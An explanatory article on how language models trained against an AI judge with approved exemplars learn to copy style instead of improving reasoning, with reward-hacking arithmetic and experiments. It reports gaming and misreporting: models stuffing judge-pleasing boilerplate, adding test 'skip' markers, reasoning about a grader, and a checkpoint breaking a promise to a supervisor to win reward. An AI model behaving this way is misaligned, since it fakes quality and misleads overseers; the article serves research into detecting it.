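# How language models learn to imitate the style of approved answers to win an AI judge's approval

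## What does it mean to copy an approved answer's style?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict text. Developers then train them further to make their answers safer and more useful. An evaluator scores the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more common. The evaluator is often a second language model, which developers guide with written principles and with example answers that people have already approved. This training can fail through style imitation, in which the model gets high scores by reproducing the phrasing, structure and caveats of the approved examples without the reasoning that got those examples approved.

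A few terms recur throughout. The policy is the language model in training. The judge is the language model whose scores or comparisons serve as the training reward. An exemplar is an approved answer that the judge sees, learns from or compares with new answers. Style means the features of an answer that can change while its claims, reasons and verdict stay the same. Substance means the considerations an answer identifies, how it weighs them, and the verdict it reaches. (In ethics that line is open to dispute, since a caveat can be part of a moral judgement.)

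### The training loop

In each round of training on moral questions, the policy receives a dilemma and writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The judge scores each answer by the principles and exemplars, or it compares the answers in pairs and a formula turns wins and losses into scores. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make answers that scored better than the rest of their group more likely and the others less likely.

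De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, ran a loop of this kind on dilemmas from classic novels. Their policy wrote eight answers to each prompt. The same model then judged all 28 possible pairs twice, once in each order, which makes 56 judgements per prompt. From the resulting rewards the algorithm computed an "advantage" for each answer:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

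Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers, so the advantage is an answer's reward minus the average reward of the other answers. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future. The advantage is a single number for the whole visible answer, which matters for style imitation. If an answer opens gracefully, misreads the dilemma and still scores above the average of the others, the algorithm reinforces the misreading along with the opening.

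### Why moral questions need a judge, and why the judge gets examples

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a judge, because a checker can compare the final number with the right one or run the code against tests. Moral questions have no such checker, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues name this as one obstacle to training on moral argument. Moral questions usually have no answer key either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rulebook for its models, acknowledges that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree".

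Developers write down principles and have a model apply them. Anthropic has written a "constitution" for its model Claude, which uses the document to write example responses that fit its values and to rank possible responses. Both the examples and the rankings can be used to train later models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a grader in more detail. The grader receives OpenAI's Model Spec, the conversation, and a short note on what compliance means in that case. It gives a score from 1 to 7 five times, and the median is used. OpenAI built this grader to measure models rather than to train them, but a judge in a training loop can work the same way. Guo and Wolfe say the Spec alone should be enough in theory, but adding the case-specific note made the grading more accurate.

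Abstract principles such as "respect people's autonomy" leave a great deal open to interpretation, a problem familiar to lawyers. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that broad standards take more work to interpret, and that AI training largely lacks the methods courts and legislatures use to keep interpretation consistent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes borrowing one of these methods, precedent, so that approved applications in borderline cases gradually settle what a principle means.

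There is some experimental support for this. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide which requests to refuse. They trained one version on reasoning that cited a long rulebook and another on reasoning based on a simple rule plus illustrative cases. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an automated attack that tricks models into giving harmful answers succeeded 38% of the time against the rulebook version and 30% against the version with cases. On Deepthought-8B, it succeeded about 79% of the time against both, although the version with cases did better against another attack. The task was safety, not moral dilemmas, and the cases shaped the model's training data rather than a judge's scores, but developers still have a reasonable motive for adding examples.

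An example that illustrates a principle also shows a style of writing, and its text doesn't mark which features belong to the decision and which to the style. For its examples, OpenAI picks hard prompts near a decision boundary and usually shows a compliant answer next to a non-compliant one. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer starts on the plan, while the violating answer first raises ethical questions about the business. The main purpose is to make the distinction clear, and a secondary purpose is to show the desired tone and style, which OpenAI finds difficult to convey in prose.

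### How an exemplar reaches the reward

An exemplar in the judge's prompt can illustrate the standard. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied this in video question answering, without training a policy. Each exemplar consisted of a question, the correct answer, a generated answer and a yes-or-no verdict. The verdicts showed the judge how to apply the grading criteria, and they could bias its own verdicts.

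Developers can also train the judge on reference answers. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to estimate the probability that a text came from a set of reference answers rather than from the policy. That probability was the policy's entire reward if the output had the right format. The judge was co-trained, meaning it kept training alongside the policy.

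The judge can also compare each new answer directly with an exemplar. Bou and colleagues tried this with a judge that stayed fixed during training. The judge had to pick the real scientific abstract from a pair in which the other was generated, and the policy earned 1 if the judge picked wrongly and 0 otherwise. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the judge two candidate answers and a reference answer to the same question. Under one set of instructions, RefEval, the judge picks the candidate that better follows the user's request, using the reference as a guide. Under another, RefMatch, it picks the candidate more similar to the reference in style as well as meaning, so a judge that rewards imitation of style is partly following its instructions.

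The policy doesn't need to see an exemplar under any of these arrangements. In the clearest demonstration, Bou and colleagues gave their policy the same generic instruction every time, to write a credible abstract for a research paper. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the instruction didn't specify a field. With the co-trained judge, the share of biomedical abstracts still rose close to 100%. The references influenced the policy only through the score it received for each answer.

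This is less mysterious than it sounds. Some early abstracts happened to be about medicine, they scored higher, and the algorithm made abstracts like them likelier. An opening phrase or a habit of ending on a caveat can spread in the same way, as long as it turns up now and then among the policy's own attempts. Keeping the exemplars secret from the policy is therefore no protection against imitation. (Direct exposure is common too: Shi and colleagues first trained their policy to reproduce the reference answers and only then brought in the judge, so any resemblance in their final models could have come from either step.)

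### A worked example

In an invented dilemma, Mara's elderly father has blacked out twice this month and has made her promise to tell no one. Every morning he drives her sister's young son to school. Should Mara keep the promise?

Suppose people have approved this answer:

> This is a painful position, and every choice has a downside. You made a promise, and your father has a right to manage his own health, but your nephew has not agreed to any risk. Your promise can oblige you to keep quiet about your father's illness, but not to let him endanger a child. I would tell your father that you have to speak, and then tell your sister today. I do not know what caused the blackouts, and a doctor may find something harmless.

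Now the policy produces an answer with the same opening, the same "on one side, on the other" layout and a closing caveat built the same way:

> This is a painful position, and every choice has a drawback. You made your father a promise and he trusts you to keep it, but you also want him to be well. A promise can be hard to keep when we worry about someone we love, but that worry doesn't give us the right to run his life. I would keep his confidence and gently encourage him to see someone. I don't know his full history, and a doctor may disagree.

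It also produces this one:

> Tell your sister. He could pass out with her kid in the car. Your dad can take chances with his own life but not with the boy's. Let him know first that you're going to do it.

The right verdict depends on the child in the car. The polished answer never mentions him and reaches the wrong verdict, at least by the standard of the approved answer. The blunt answer reaches the right one in four sentences.

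Suppose the judge gives the polished answer 3 points for substance and the blunt answer 6, but gives the polished answer another 4 points just for sounding like the exemplar. Those 4 points are a style bonus, the part of a judge's score that is due to style alone. The totals are 7 and 6. If two other answers in the group score 4 and 3, the formula above gives the polished answer an advantage of about +2.7 and the blunt one about +1.3. Training reinforces both answers, but reinforces the polished one, which overlooks the child, about twice as strongly. Without the style bonus, the judge would have ranked the blunt answer higher. These numbers are made up, and whether real judges give bonuses this large is an empirical question.

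### Reward hacking, flattery and honest learning

The judge's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that developers want but cannot measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the intended quality, or while worsening it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also reports a stricter definition, which requires true performance to fall. It notes that when an AI judge supplies the reward, the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases.

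A case from legal compliance review shows why the broader definition suits style imitation better. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automatic optimiser that kept rewriting a document-reviewing agent's instructions to raise its scores. One judge compared the agent's written reasons with a human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimiser had the agent wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of those keywords. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. The strict definition would not cover this case because nothing got worse.

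A rising score is therefore weak evidence by itself. One remedy is a reference evaluator, a stronger or independent evaluator that plays no part in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three leading models this way on medical and scientific questions. When a weak judge scored answers during training, the proxy reward climbed steeply while the panel's scores levelled off. Training past the point where the two rise together is called overoptimization. The training judge in this study worked from written criteria, without exemplars.

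Style imitation is easy to confuse with sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Wang and colleagues list them as separate manifestations of reward hacking, though a model can do both. A sycophantic model adapts its answer to the user, so it would praise Mara for keeping her word if she sounded proud of it, and for speaking up if she sounded ready to. A model that imitates style would open with the painful position in either case, because it copies the exemplar.

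Honest learning by example is harder to distinguish from copying style, because a person who studies good answers also picks up some of their wording. The difference is whether the learner picks up more than the style. Suppose the nephew now takes the bus and Mara's father has stopped driving. A model that learned from the exemplar why the promise gave way should reconsider its verdict, but a model that learned only the style has no reason to treat this case differently from the original.

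Formulaic wording alone does not show whether a response is sound. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the smallest trained model opened nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately" and a stock phrase such as "I must inform you". Many of those responses were truthful. The template seemed to earn high reward whatever the content, and identifying the sound responses required checking their content separately.

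### What experiments have covered so far

A full test of style imitation in ethics would need a reward based on moral exemplars, a policy trained on it, and separate measurements of style and substance. No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to combine all three, though the closest ones each cover part of this.

| Study | Task | Exemplars behind the reward | What the optimisation changed | Style and substance measured apart |
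|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Moral dilemmas | None; the judge compared the policy's own answers | The policy | Yes |
| Bou and colleagues | Scientific abstracts | Real abstracts | The policy | No |
| Shi and colleagues | General chat | Answers from a stronger model | The policy | No, apart from a correction for length on one benchmark |
| Wahi | Legal compliance review | Human reviewers' written reasons | The agent's instructions | Yes |

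In the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, which is closest in subject, the policy took on a new register, a consistent set of stylistic features, without better moral judgement. In the case that Wahi reports, which is closest in mechanism, the score rose through wording that matched what a judge looked for in an approved text. It is plausible to infer from these two results that a policy trained against moral exemplars would raise its score by copying their style without improving its moral judgement, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

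## Why can copying style pay sooner than reasoning better?

A policy can raise its score by reasoning better or by sounding more like the exemplars, and training reinforces whichever works. To see which is likely to work first, it helps to split the judge's score into three parts:

$$s_i = q_i + b_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $q_i$ is the credit for substance, $b_i$ is the style bonus, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, the part that would come out differently if the judge scored the same answer again. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the score in the same way, with true quality as the first term and all of the judge's biases as the second. Noise favours no particular kind of answer, so it mostly cancels out over thousands of answers. The bonus goes to the same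 features every time, so its effect builds up. (Real scores need not add up this neatly. A judge might give a polished opening more credit in a weak answer than in a strong one.)

### From scores to rewards

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It measures an answer's advantage as the distance from the group's mean score, in standard deviations:

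$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

Older algorithms train a second network to predict how well an answer should score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory by using the group's mean instead. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a formula that leaves each answer out of its own average and skips the division, but it ranks the answers in the same order and gives each the same sign.

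Suppose, ignoring noise, that the policy writes four answers, and the first and third each earn a bonus of 0.3 for having the exemplar's style.

| Answer | Substance | Style bonus | Score | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.15 |

The mean score is 0.65. Dividing each answer's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, about 0.11, gives answers 1 to 4 advantages of +0.45, −0.45, +1.34 and −1.34. Training therefore reinforces answer 1, which has the weakest substance, and discourages answer 2, which has the best. Without the bonus, the mean would be 0.5, answer 1 would be 0.1 below it and answer 2 would be 0.1 above it.

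Answer 2 scores below the group's average because the style bonus raises that average by 0.15, while answer 2's substance is only 0.1 above average. In general, training reinforces an answer without the style only if its substance beats the group's average by more than the average bonus.

Frequency matters as much as the size of the bonus. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers has some habit worth $\beta$ points. Other things equal, those answers score $\beta(1-p)$ above the mean, so the total push towards the habit, averaged over all answers, is $\beta p(1-p)$. In Mara's dilemma, say 30% of the policy's attempts open the way the exemplar does, for a bonus of 0.3, while only 2% notice the nephew in the car, which is worth 0.5. The push towards the opening is 0.063 and the push towards noticing the child is about 0.01. The opening gets more than six times as much reinforcement, although the reasoning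 is worth more points. With groups of eight, about 85% of the groups would contain no answer that notices the child at all, and the policy can learn nothing about him from those. (All these numbers are invented.)

The incentive to copy a style fades as more answers adopt it. Once every answer opens the same way, the bonus raises all the scores equally and cancels out of the advantage, so differences in substance should count again. It would be a mistake to rely on this, though, because some styles come in degrees. A policy can often add one more caveat, and it may never stop being rewarded for doing so. Better-reasoned answers may also have become rarer by the time substance counts again.

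In one mathematics experiment, models became more accurate early in training when rewarded for format alone. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a reward of 1 for any properly formatted solution, correct or not. For about 15 training steps, accuracy rose just as it did under a reward for correct answers, and those steps brought over 85% of the improvement. After that, the format-only run hardly improved.

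In this case, the formatting itself helped. Qwen-Math-7B rose from 36.6% to 51.6% when rewarded only for format, compared with 53.0% when rewarded for correct answers. Xin and colleagues think their models already had most of the mathematical knowledge but lacked good working habits. A Llama-based model gained less from format, reaching 30.4% with the format reward and 38.7% with the reward for correct answers. So an early change of style can help, but only as far as the policy already has the ability that the style brings out. It is an open question whether better layout would bring out better moral reasoning in the same way.

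### A judge with one known bias

In ordinary training, nobody sees how much of the reward comes from an answer's substance and how much from its style. To separate the two, Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately added a stylistic bias to the reward, in a setup they call CHERRL. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge checks only for one stylistic feature. The model being trained receives the first judge's score, called the "clean" reward, plus 0.5 if the second judge finds the feature.

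The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The team trained the policy on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. On each dataset they tried four features, one per run: particular words, a tone of kind wishes, self-praise, and a rigid format (on VerInstruct, a three-part structure). The experiments didn't involve exemplars or moral questions. The clean judge is a language model and has biases too, but when two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by only 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

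The team dated the start of the hacking to the first step at which two smoothed signals both passed their thresholds. The first signal was the reward gap, the average difference between the biased and the clean reward. The bonus is either 0 or 0.5, so the gap is half the share of answers in which the second judge found the feature. The second signal was shortcut prevalence, the share of top-scoring answers that showed the feature according to fixed text-matching rules. Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so the team tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and prevalences from 15% to 30%, and took the most common starting step.

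| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range over the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

In these six runs, the biased reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. The other two runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, showed no hacking, even though the bonus was just as large. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy produced those features so rarely on those tasks that training had almost nothing to reinforce.

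The models that learned to hack the reward also did worse than the cleanly trained model on tests outside the training loop. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7 and the model trained on the clean reward scored 33.3. The models trained with a word bonus or a format bonus both scored 27.3, and the one trained with a self-praise bonus scored 23.7. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The models trained with word and tone bonuses scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they still improved slightly but lost most of the gain from clean training. The self-praise model fell to 36.1.

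Not every test showed this. On Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct model with the self-praise habit scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one scored 8.5. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's evaluator may favor the same habits. A developer who checked a hacked policy only with another AI judge could easily miss the damage.

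The team built an agent that compares early and late answers in the training logs, without access to the clean scores. It dated the onset in all six runs, with a total error of 120 steps. Simpler monitors that read a fixed sample of answers one at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

### Discoverability and exploitability

One bonus took hold at step 68 and another of the same size at step 478. To explain the difference, Wang, Hao and colleagues separate two properties of a bias: discoverability, which is how soon the policy starts to benefit from it, as measured by the onset, and exploitability, which is how fast the habit spreads afterwards.

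Their explanation for discoverability is that some features already occur together with good answers. They measure this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Count an answer as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. The odds ratio is then the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{w/x}{y/z}$$

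If $w$ successful answers have a feature and $x$ lack it, while $y$ unsuccessful answers have it and $z$ lack it, the feature's odds ratio is $(w/x)/(y/z)$. When the ratio is above 1, the feature is more common among successful answers, so the clean reward and the bonus both strengthen it. When it is below 1, the clean reward works against the bonus. Self-praise had odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 and took over 450 steps to catch on, while features with ratios near 1 mostly caught on within about 120.

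The evidence for this is thin, because there are only six runs and the researchers' reruns with a smaller and a larger bonus fit the pattern poorly. With a bonus of 0.3, the format feature on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word feature on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), yet hacking began later (step 316 against step 133). The same reversal appeared with a bonus of 1.0, where hacking began at steps 262 and 70 respectively. Wang, Hao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the relationship held at every bonus size. A safer reading is that the odds ratio is one of several influences on when hacking begins, and that the difficulty of producing the feature may also delay it.

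The researchers explain a feature's exploitability by how difficult it is for the policy to produce. They asked the untrained policy 300 times to produce each feature. It produced the words every time, the tone in 98.67% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. Format was also the only feature that spread slowly after its onset in training, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A larger bonus brought the onset forward, from step 133 to step 70 for words on HealthBench, but it did little to speed up the spread of format once it had begun.

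Exemplars probably favour early discovery, though this is an inference, since CHERRL had no exemplars. People approve answers that reason well, and such answers usually also sound measured and have a clear layout, so style and quality occur together in the approved set. They probably also occur together in the policy's own early attempts, because the policy learned from text in which careful thinking and careful phrasing often come from the same writers. If so, the exemplars' style would have an odds ratio above 1 from the start, and even a perfectly fair judge would strengthen it for a while. The style bonus would then add to that trend. Exploitability should also be high, because openings and caveats are easy to write.

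*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, points out that in law, too, readers treat the surface features of writing as signs of expertise, so a model can make mistakes that lay people are badly placed to notice. Moral writing has its own signs of seriousness, and a judge that has seen them only in good answers is unlikely to discount them.

### Predicting which loophole comes first

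The two runs without hacking suggest that a judge's weakness matters only if the policy happens to produce answers that exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction and tested it on maths problems. Their judges accepted or rejected each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, but such judges sometimes accept degenerate answers that contain no mathematics. Before training, the researchers measured how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of degenerate answer and how often the judge accepted that kind. They call the product of these two rates "exposure". Multiplying exposure by the 256 answers in each training step gives the expected number of rewards per step for that kind of answer.

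The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these answers by itself in only 19 of 174,760 samples. The researchers therefore planted the patterns first, by fine-tuning the policy on data that contained each of them at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They did 36 training runs, including three controls without planted patterns, with seven different judges. A pattern took hold in 12 runs, and the first to do so was always the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the pattern that the policy produced most often came first in only two.

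In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six. In four more runs, they blocked one pattern by rule, and the recorded prediction was correct in three.

Hacking appeared only on hard problems. GRPO's normalisation explains much of this. When a share $q$ of a group of eight answers gets accepted, each accepted answer has an advantage of

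$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the weaker judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard maths problems and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones. An accepted trick therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems, where it was often the only accepted answer in its group. Moral dilemmas that the policy seldom handles well could have the same effect, because a style bonus stands out most when few answers score well on substance. Extending the result from maths to ethics is a guess, though, because a moral judge usually gives graded scores instead of accepting or rejecting answers.

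A model can replace the first pattern it learns with another. In three of the two-pattern runs, the second pattern took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The judge accepted the second pattern more often. At the start, the pattern that collects the most rewards takes over. Once most answers in every group use it, they are compared mainly with each other, and only a pattern that the judge rewards even more can score above the group's mean. By analogy, a policy might first pick up a common opening from the exemplars and later settle on a rarer feature that the judge rewards more.

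These results come from one small policy and from tricks much cruder than a well-placed caveat. The tricks' low natural rate makes style imitation look more likely. No pattern in the main runs took hold with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded answers per step, and at the policy's natural rate the exposure would have been less than 0.03. If, without being planted, a tactful closing caveat appeared in one answer in ten and tipped the judge's decision one time in five, its exposure would be about 5 with 256 answers per step.

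### A habit or a strategy?

Nothing in this account requires the policy to know that a judge exists. The small model that began nearly every response with "Unfortunately", in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, very likely picked up the habit without any such knowledge. It had only 0.6 billion parameters. (The Llama models in the same study showed only mild versions, such as opening with "Certainly" and closing with a stock offer of more information.)

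A more capable model might instead work out what its judge wants and write accordingly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a version of OpenAI's o3 model received a request for a random odd number, along with stray text describing a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they stress that a model can also hack its reward through a narrow learned habit, such as always adding a "skip" marker to difficult software tests, without ever reasoning about the reward process.

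A model that writes what it believes the grader likes is hard to distinguish from one that has only learned a habit, because both score well as long as the judge's taste stays the same. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain coding style, such as double quotation marks, and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The two copies should differ in style if the model follows its beliefs about the grader, but write much the same if it only has a habit. The documents gave leadership the opposite preference because a model might otherwise adopt the grader's taste on the assumption that users share it.

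They applied this to four checkpoints, versions saved at successive stages of an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. Its choices changed little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership. The team also tested honesty with a task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%.

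This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce more than habits, though it comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. One evaluation included moral dilemmas, but for this comparison the researchers scored only the style of the code, and the rise there was smaller and less certain. Højmark and colleagues also caution that the boundary between habit and reward-seeking isn't sharp, since models can be more or less aware of their situation.

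In style imitation, a policy acting from habit and one seeking reward would behave differently after the judge changed. The habitual policy would keep opening with "This is a painful position" after developers replaced the exemplars with blunt ones, until further training removed the habit. The reward-seeking policy could switch as soon as it learned what the judge now rewards. It might also be an exception to the rule that Lyu and colleagues found, because it could adopt a feature it had almost never produced without first hitting on it by chance.

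## What happens when the judge compares answers with an approved example?

A judge that scores answers by their similarity to approved ones seems to encourage the policy to imitate style, because style is usually the easiest thing to copy. Whether the policy learns to imitate more than style may depend on whether the judge keeps learning. Bou and colleagues, at the company Edison Scientific, tried both a frozen judge, which stays the same throughout training, and a co-trained judge, which learns alongside the policy. They call the co-trained version Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). Their RAL results are the best evidence so far that imitation can go beyond style.

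### A frozen judge and 125 abstracts about oysters

The frozen judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It had to pick the real abstract from each pair, which looked easy because it was told in its prompt that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical. The policy, Qwen3-8B, earned a reward each time it fooled Haiku.

The reward rose steadily over 2,000 training steps, but 125 of the 128 abstracts in the final sample were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. Their wording differed, so a simple search for repeated text could have missed the problem. Bou and colleagues print two of these abstracts in full, both of which earned the full reward. Both describe exposing oysters to polyethylene particles for 28 days, give an average shell length of 57.2 mm, and consist mostly of enzyme readings and significance tests.

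The policy never started writing about biomedicine. Haiku classified its abstracts as non-biomedical under a separate prompt, which counted environmental toxicology as outside the field. Yet as the judge, Haiku had kept choosing abstracts about oysters over real medical research. The paper doesn't establish why, but my best guess is that they were dense with measurements, as real abstracts in any field typically are.

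### How a co-trained judge sets the reward

In RAL, each round of training has five steps:

1. The policy reads a prompt and writes several answers, usually eight, reasoning privately before each one.
2. A program checks the format. Malformed answers earn 0 and stay out of the judge's training data.
3. The judge reads the prompt and one final answer, without the reasoning. It must output a single letter, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and the probability it gives to A is the reward.
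4. GRPO makes the answers that beat their group's average more likely.
5. The judge trains on reference answers labelled A and the policy's answers labelled B.

Training skips the judge's update while the judge's recent accuracy is above a threshold, which was 75% in most of the tasks. This keeps the judge from becoming too accurate. If it recognised every generated answer with certainty, it would score them all near zero, and the policy would have little to learn from.

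For the biomedical abstracts, the co-trained judge was Qwen3-14B and the reference set contained 5,000 real abstracts. Nearly all the policy's abstracts became biomedical. Meanwhile, their diversity, measured by how far apart they were in meaning, fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

Co-training may not explain the whole difference, because the judges were also different models with different scoring methods. Haiku compared two abstracts and gave a reward of 0 or 1, while the Qwen judge read one abstract at a time and gave a probability. Haiku also never trained on the reference set.

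A cleaner comparison comes from general chat. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using a judge that learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the small model's. In one run, they trained the judge first and then froze it. After about 300 steps, the small model was exploiting the judge's scoring with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When they instead trained the same kind of judge alongside the small model, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

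Ye and colleagues report no sign of reward hacking in the co-trained runs, which slightly overstates the result. On the main test set, their largest policy's answers grew from 322 to 439 tokens on average, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged 329. The team also chose which checkpoint to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length. Still, co-training clearly prevented the runaway growth.

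### Why the judge may have to look deeper

Bou and colleagues explain their results as a kind of curriculum. At first, the judge can tell the policy's answers from the references by superficial cues such as length and word choice. Once the policy learns to match those cues, the judge can improve only by finding deeper differences.

A little arithmetic shows why this could work. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a standard formula for the score that an ideal co-trained judge would give to an answer with some feature $z$:

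$$D(z) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z) + p_{\text{policy}}(z)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}(z)$ is the share of reference answers that have the feature, and $p_{\text{policy}}(z)$ is the share of the policy's answers that do. Suppose 90% of approved moral answers end with a caveat, but only 10% of the policy's answers do. A judge that uses only this feature scores an answer 0.9 with a caveat and 0.1 without one. Once the policy also adds a caveat 90% of the time, both kinds of answer score 0.5, so adding one no longer helps. If the policy goes past that to 99%, an answer with a caveat scores about 0.48 and one without scores about 0.91.

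A frozen judge would keep giving 0.9 to answers with a caveat and 0.1 to answers without one, however common caveats became. Co-training therefore removes the incentive to keep adding more of a rewarded style.

Suppose that 95% of the approved answers account for everyone the decision puts at risk, but only 5% of the policy's answers do. This difference remains after the caveats match, and a judge that can recognise it will reward it. But the formula describes an ideal judge, and a real one may never learn to recognise this feature. Some of the policy's answers must also account for the nephew in the car, or even an ideal judge will have nothing to reward.

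The evidence for the curriculum is indirect. In the abstract experiments, the judge's accuracy repeatedly fell and recovered, as one would expect if the policy kept finding new ways to fool the judge and the judge kept learning to detect them. But the same pattern could arise if the policy were reusing old tricks. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) observed this in *Escaping the Verifier*, where the judge compared each answer with an expert's answer to the same question. The policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones as the judge lost the ability to detect them.

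Their solution was to keep showing the judge the policy's past answers as well as its current ones. Without the past answers, accuracy on a set of maths problems was 35.4% instead of 41.3%. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also finds that old answers in the judge's training data stabilise the reward. Bou and colleagues did the same in their last experiment, and their judge still recognised old answers while new ones fooled it. That makes circling less likely in that experiment, but nobody measured which features the judge relied on at each stage.

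### Matching an exact checker

If the judge learns what makes a reference answer good, a policy trained on its scores should do well on problems with known solutions. Bou and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In the multiplication task, the policy multiplied two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, it wrote a line of code that combined given numbers to reach a target. In the chemistry task, it converted a molecule's structure, written as a line of text, into a chemical formula. A program could check every answer, but RAL used it only for evaluation. Other policies were trained directly on the program's results or fine-tuned in the ordinary way to reproduce the reference answers.

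| Task | Exact reward | RAL, judge as large as the policy | RAL, largest judge | Fine-tuning on the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 | 0.005 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 | 0.449 |
| Chemistry | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 | 0.945 |

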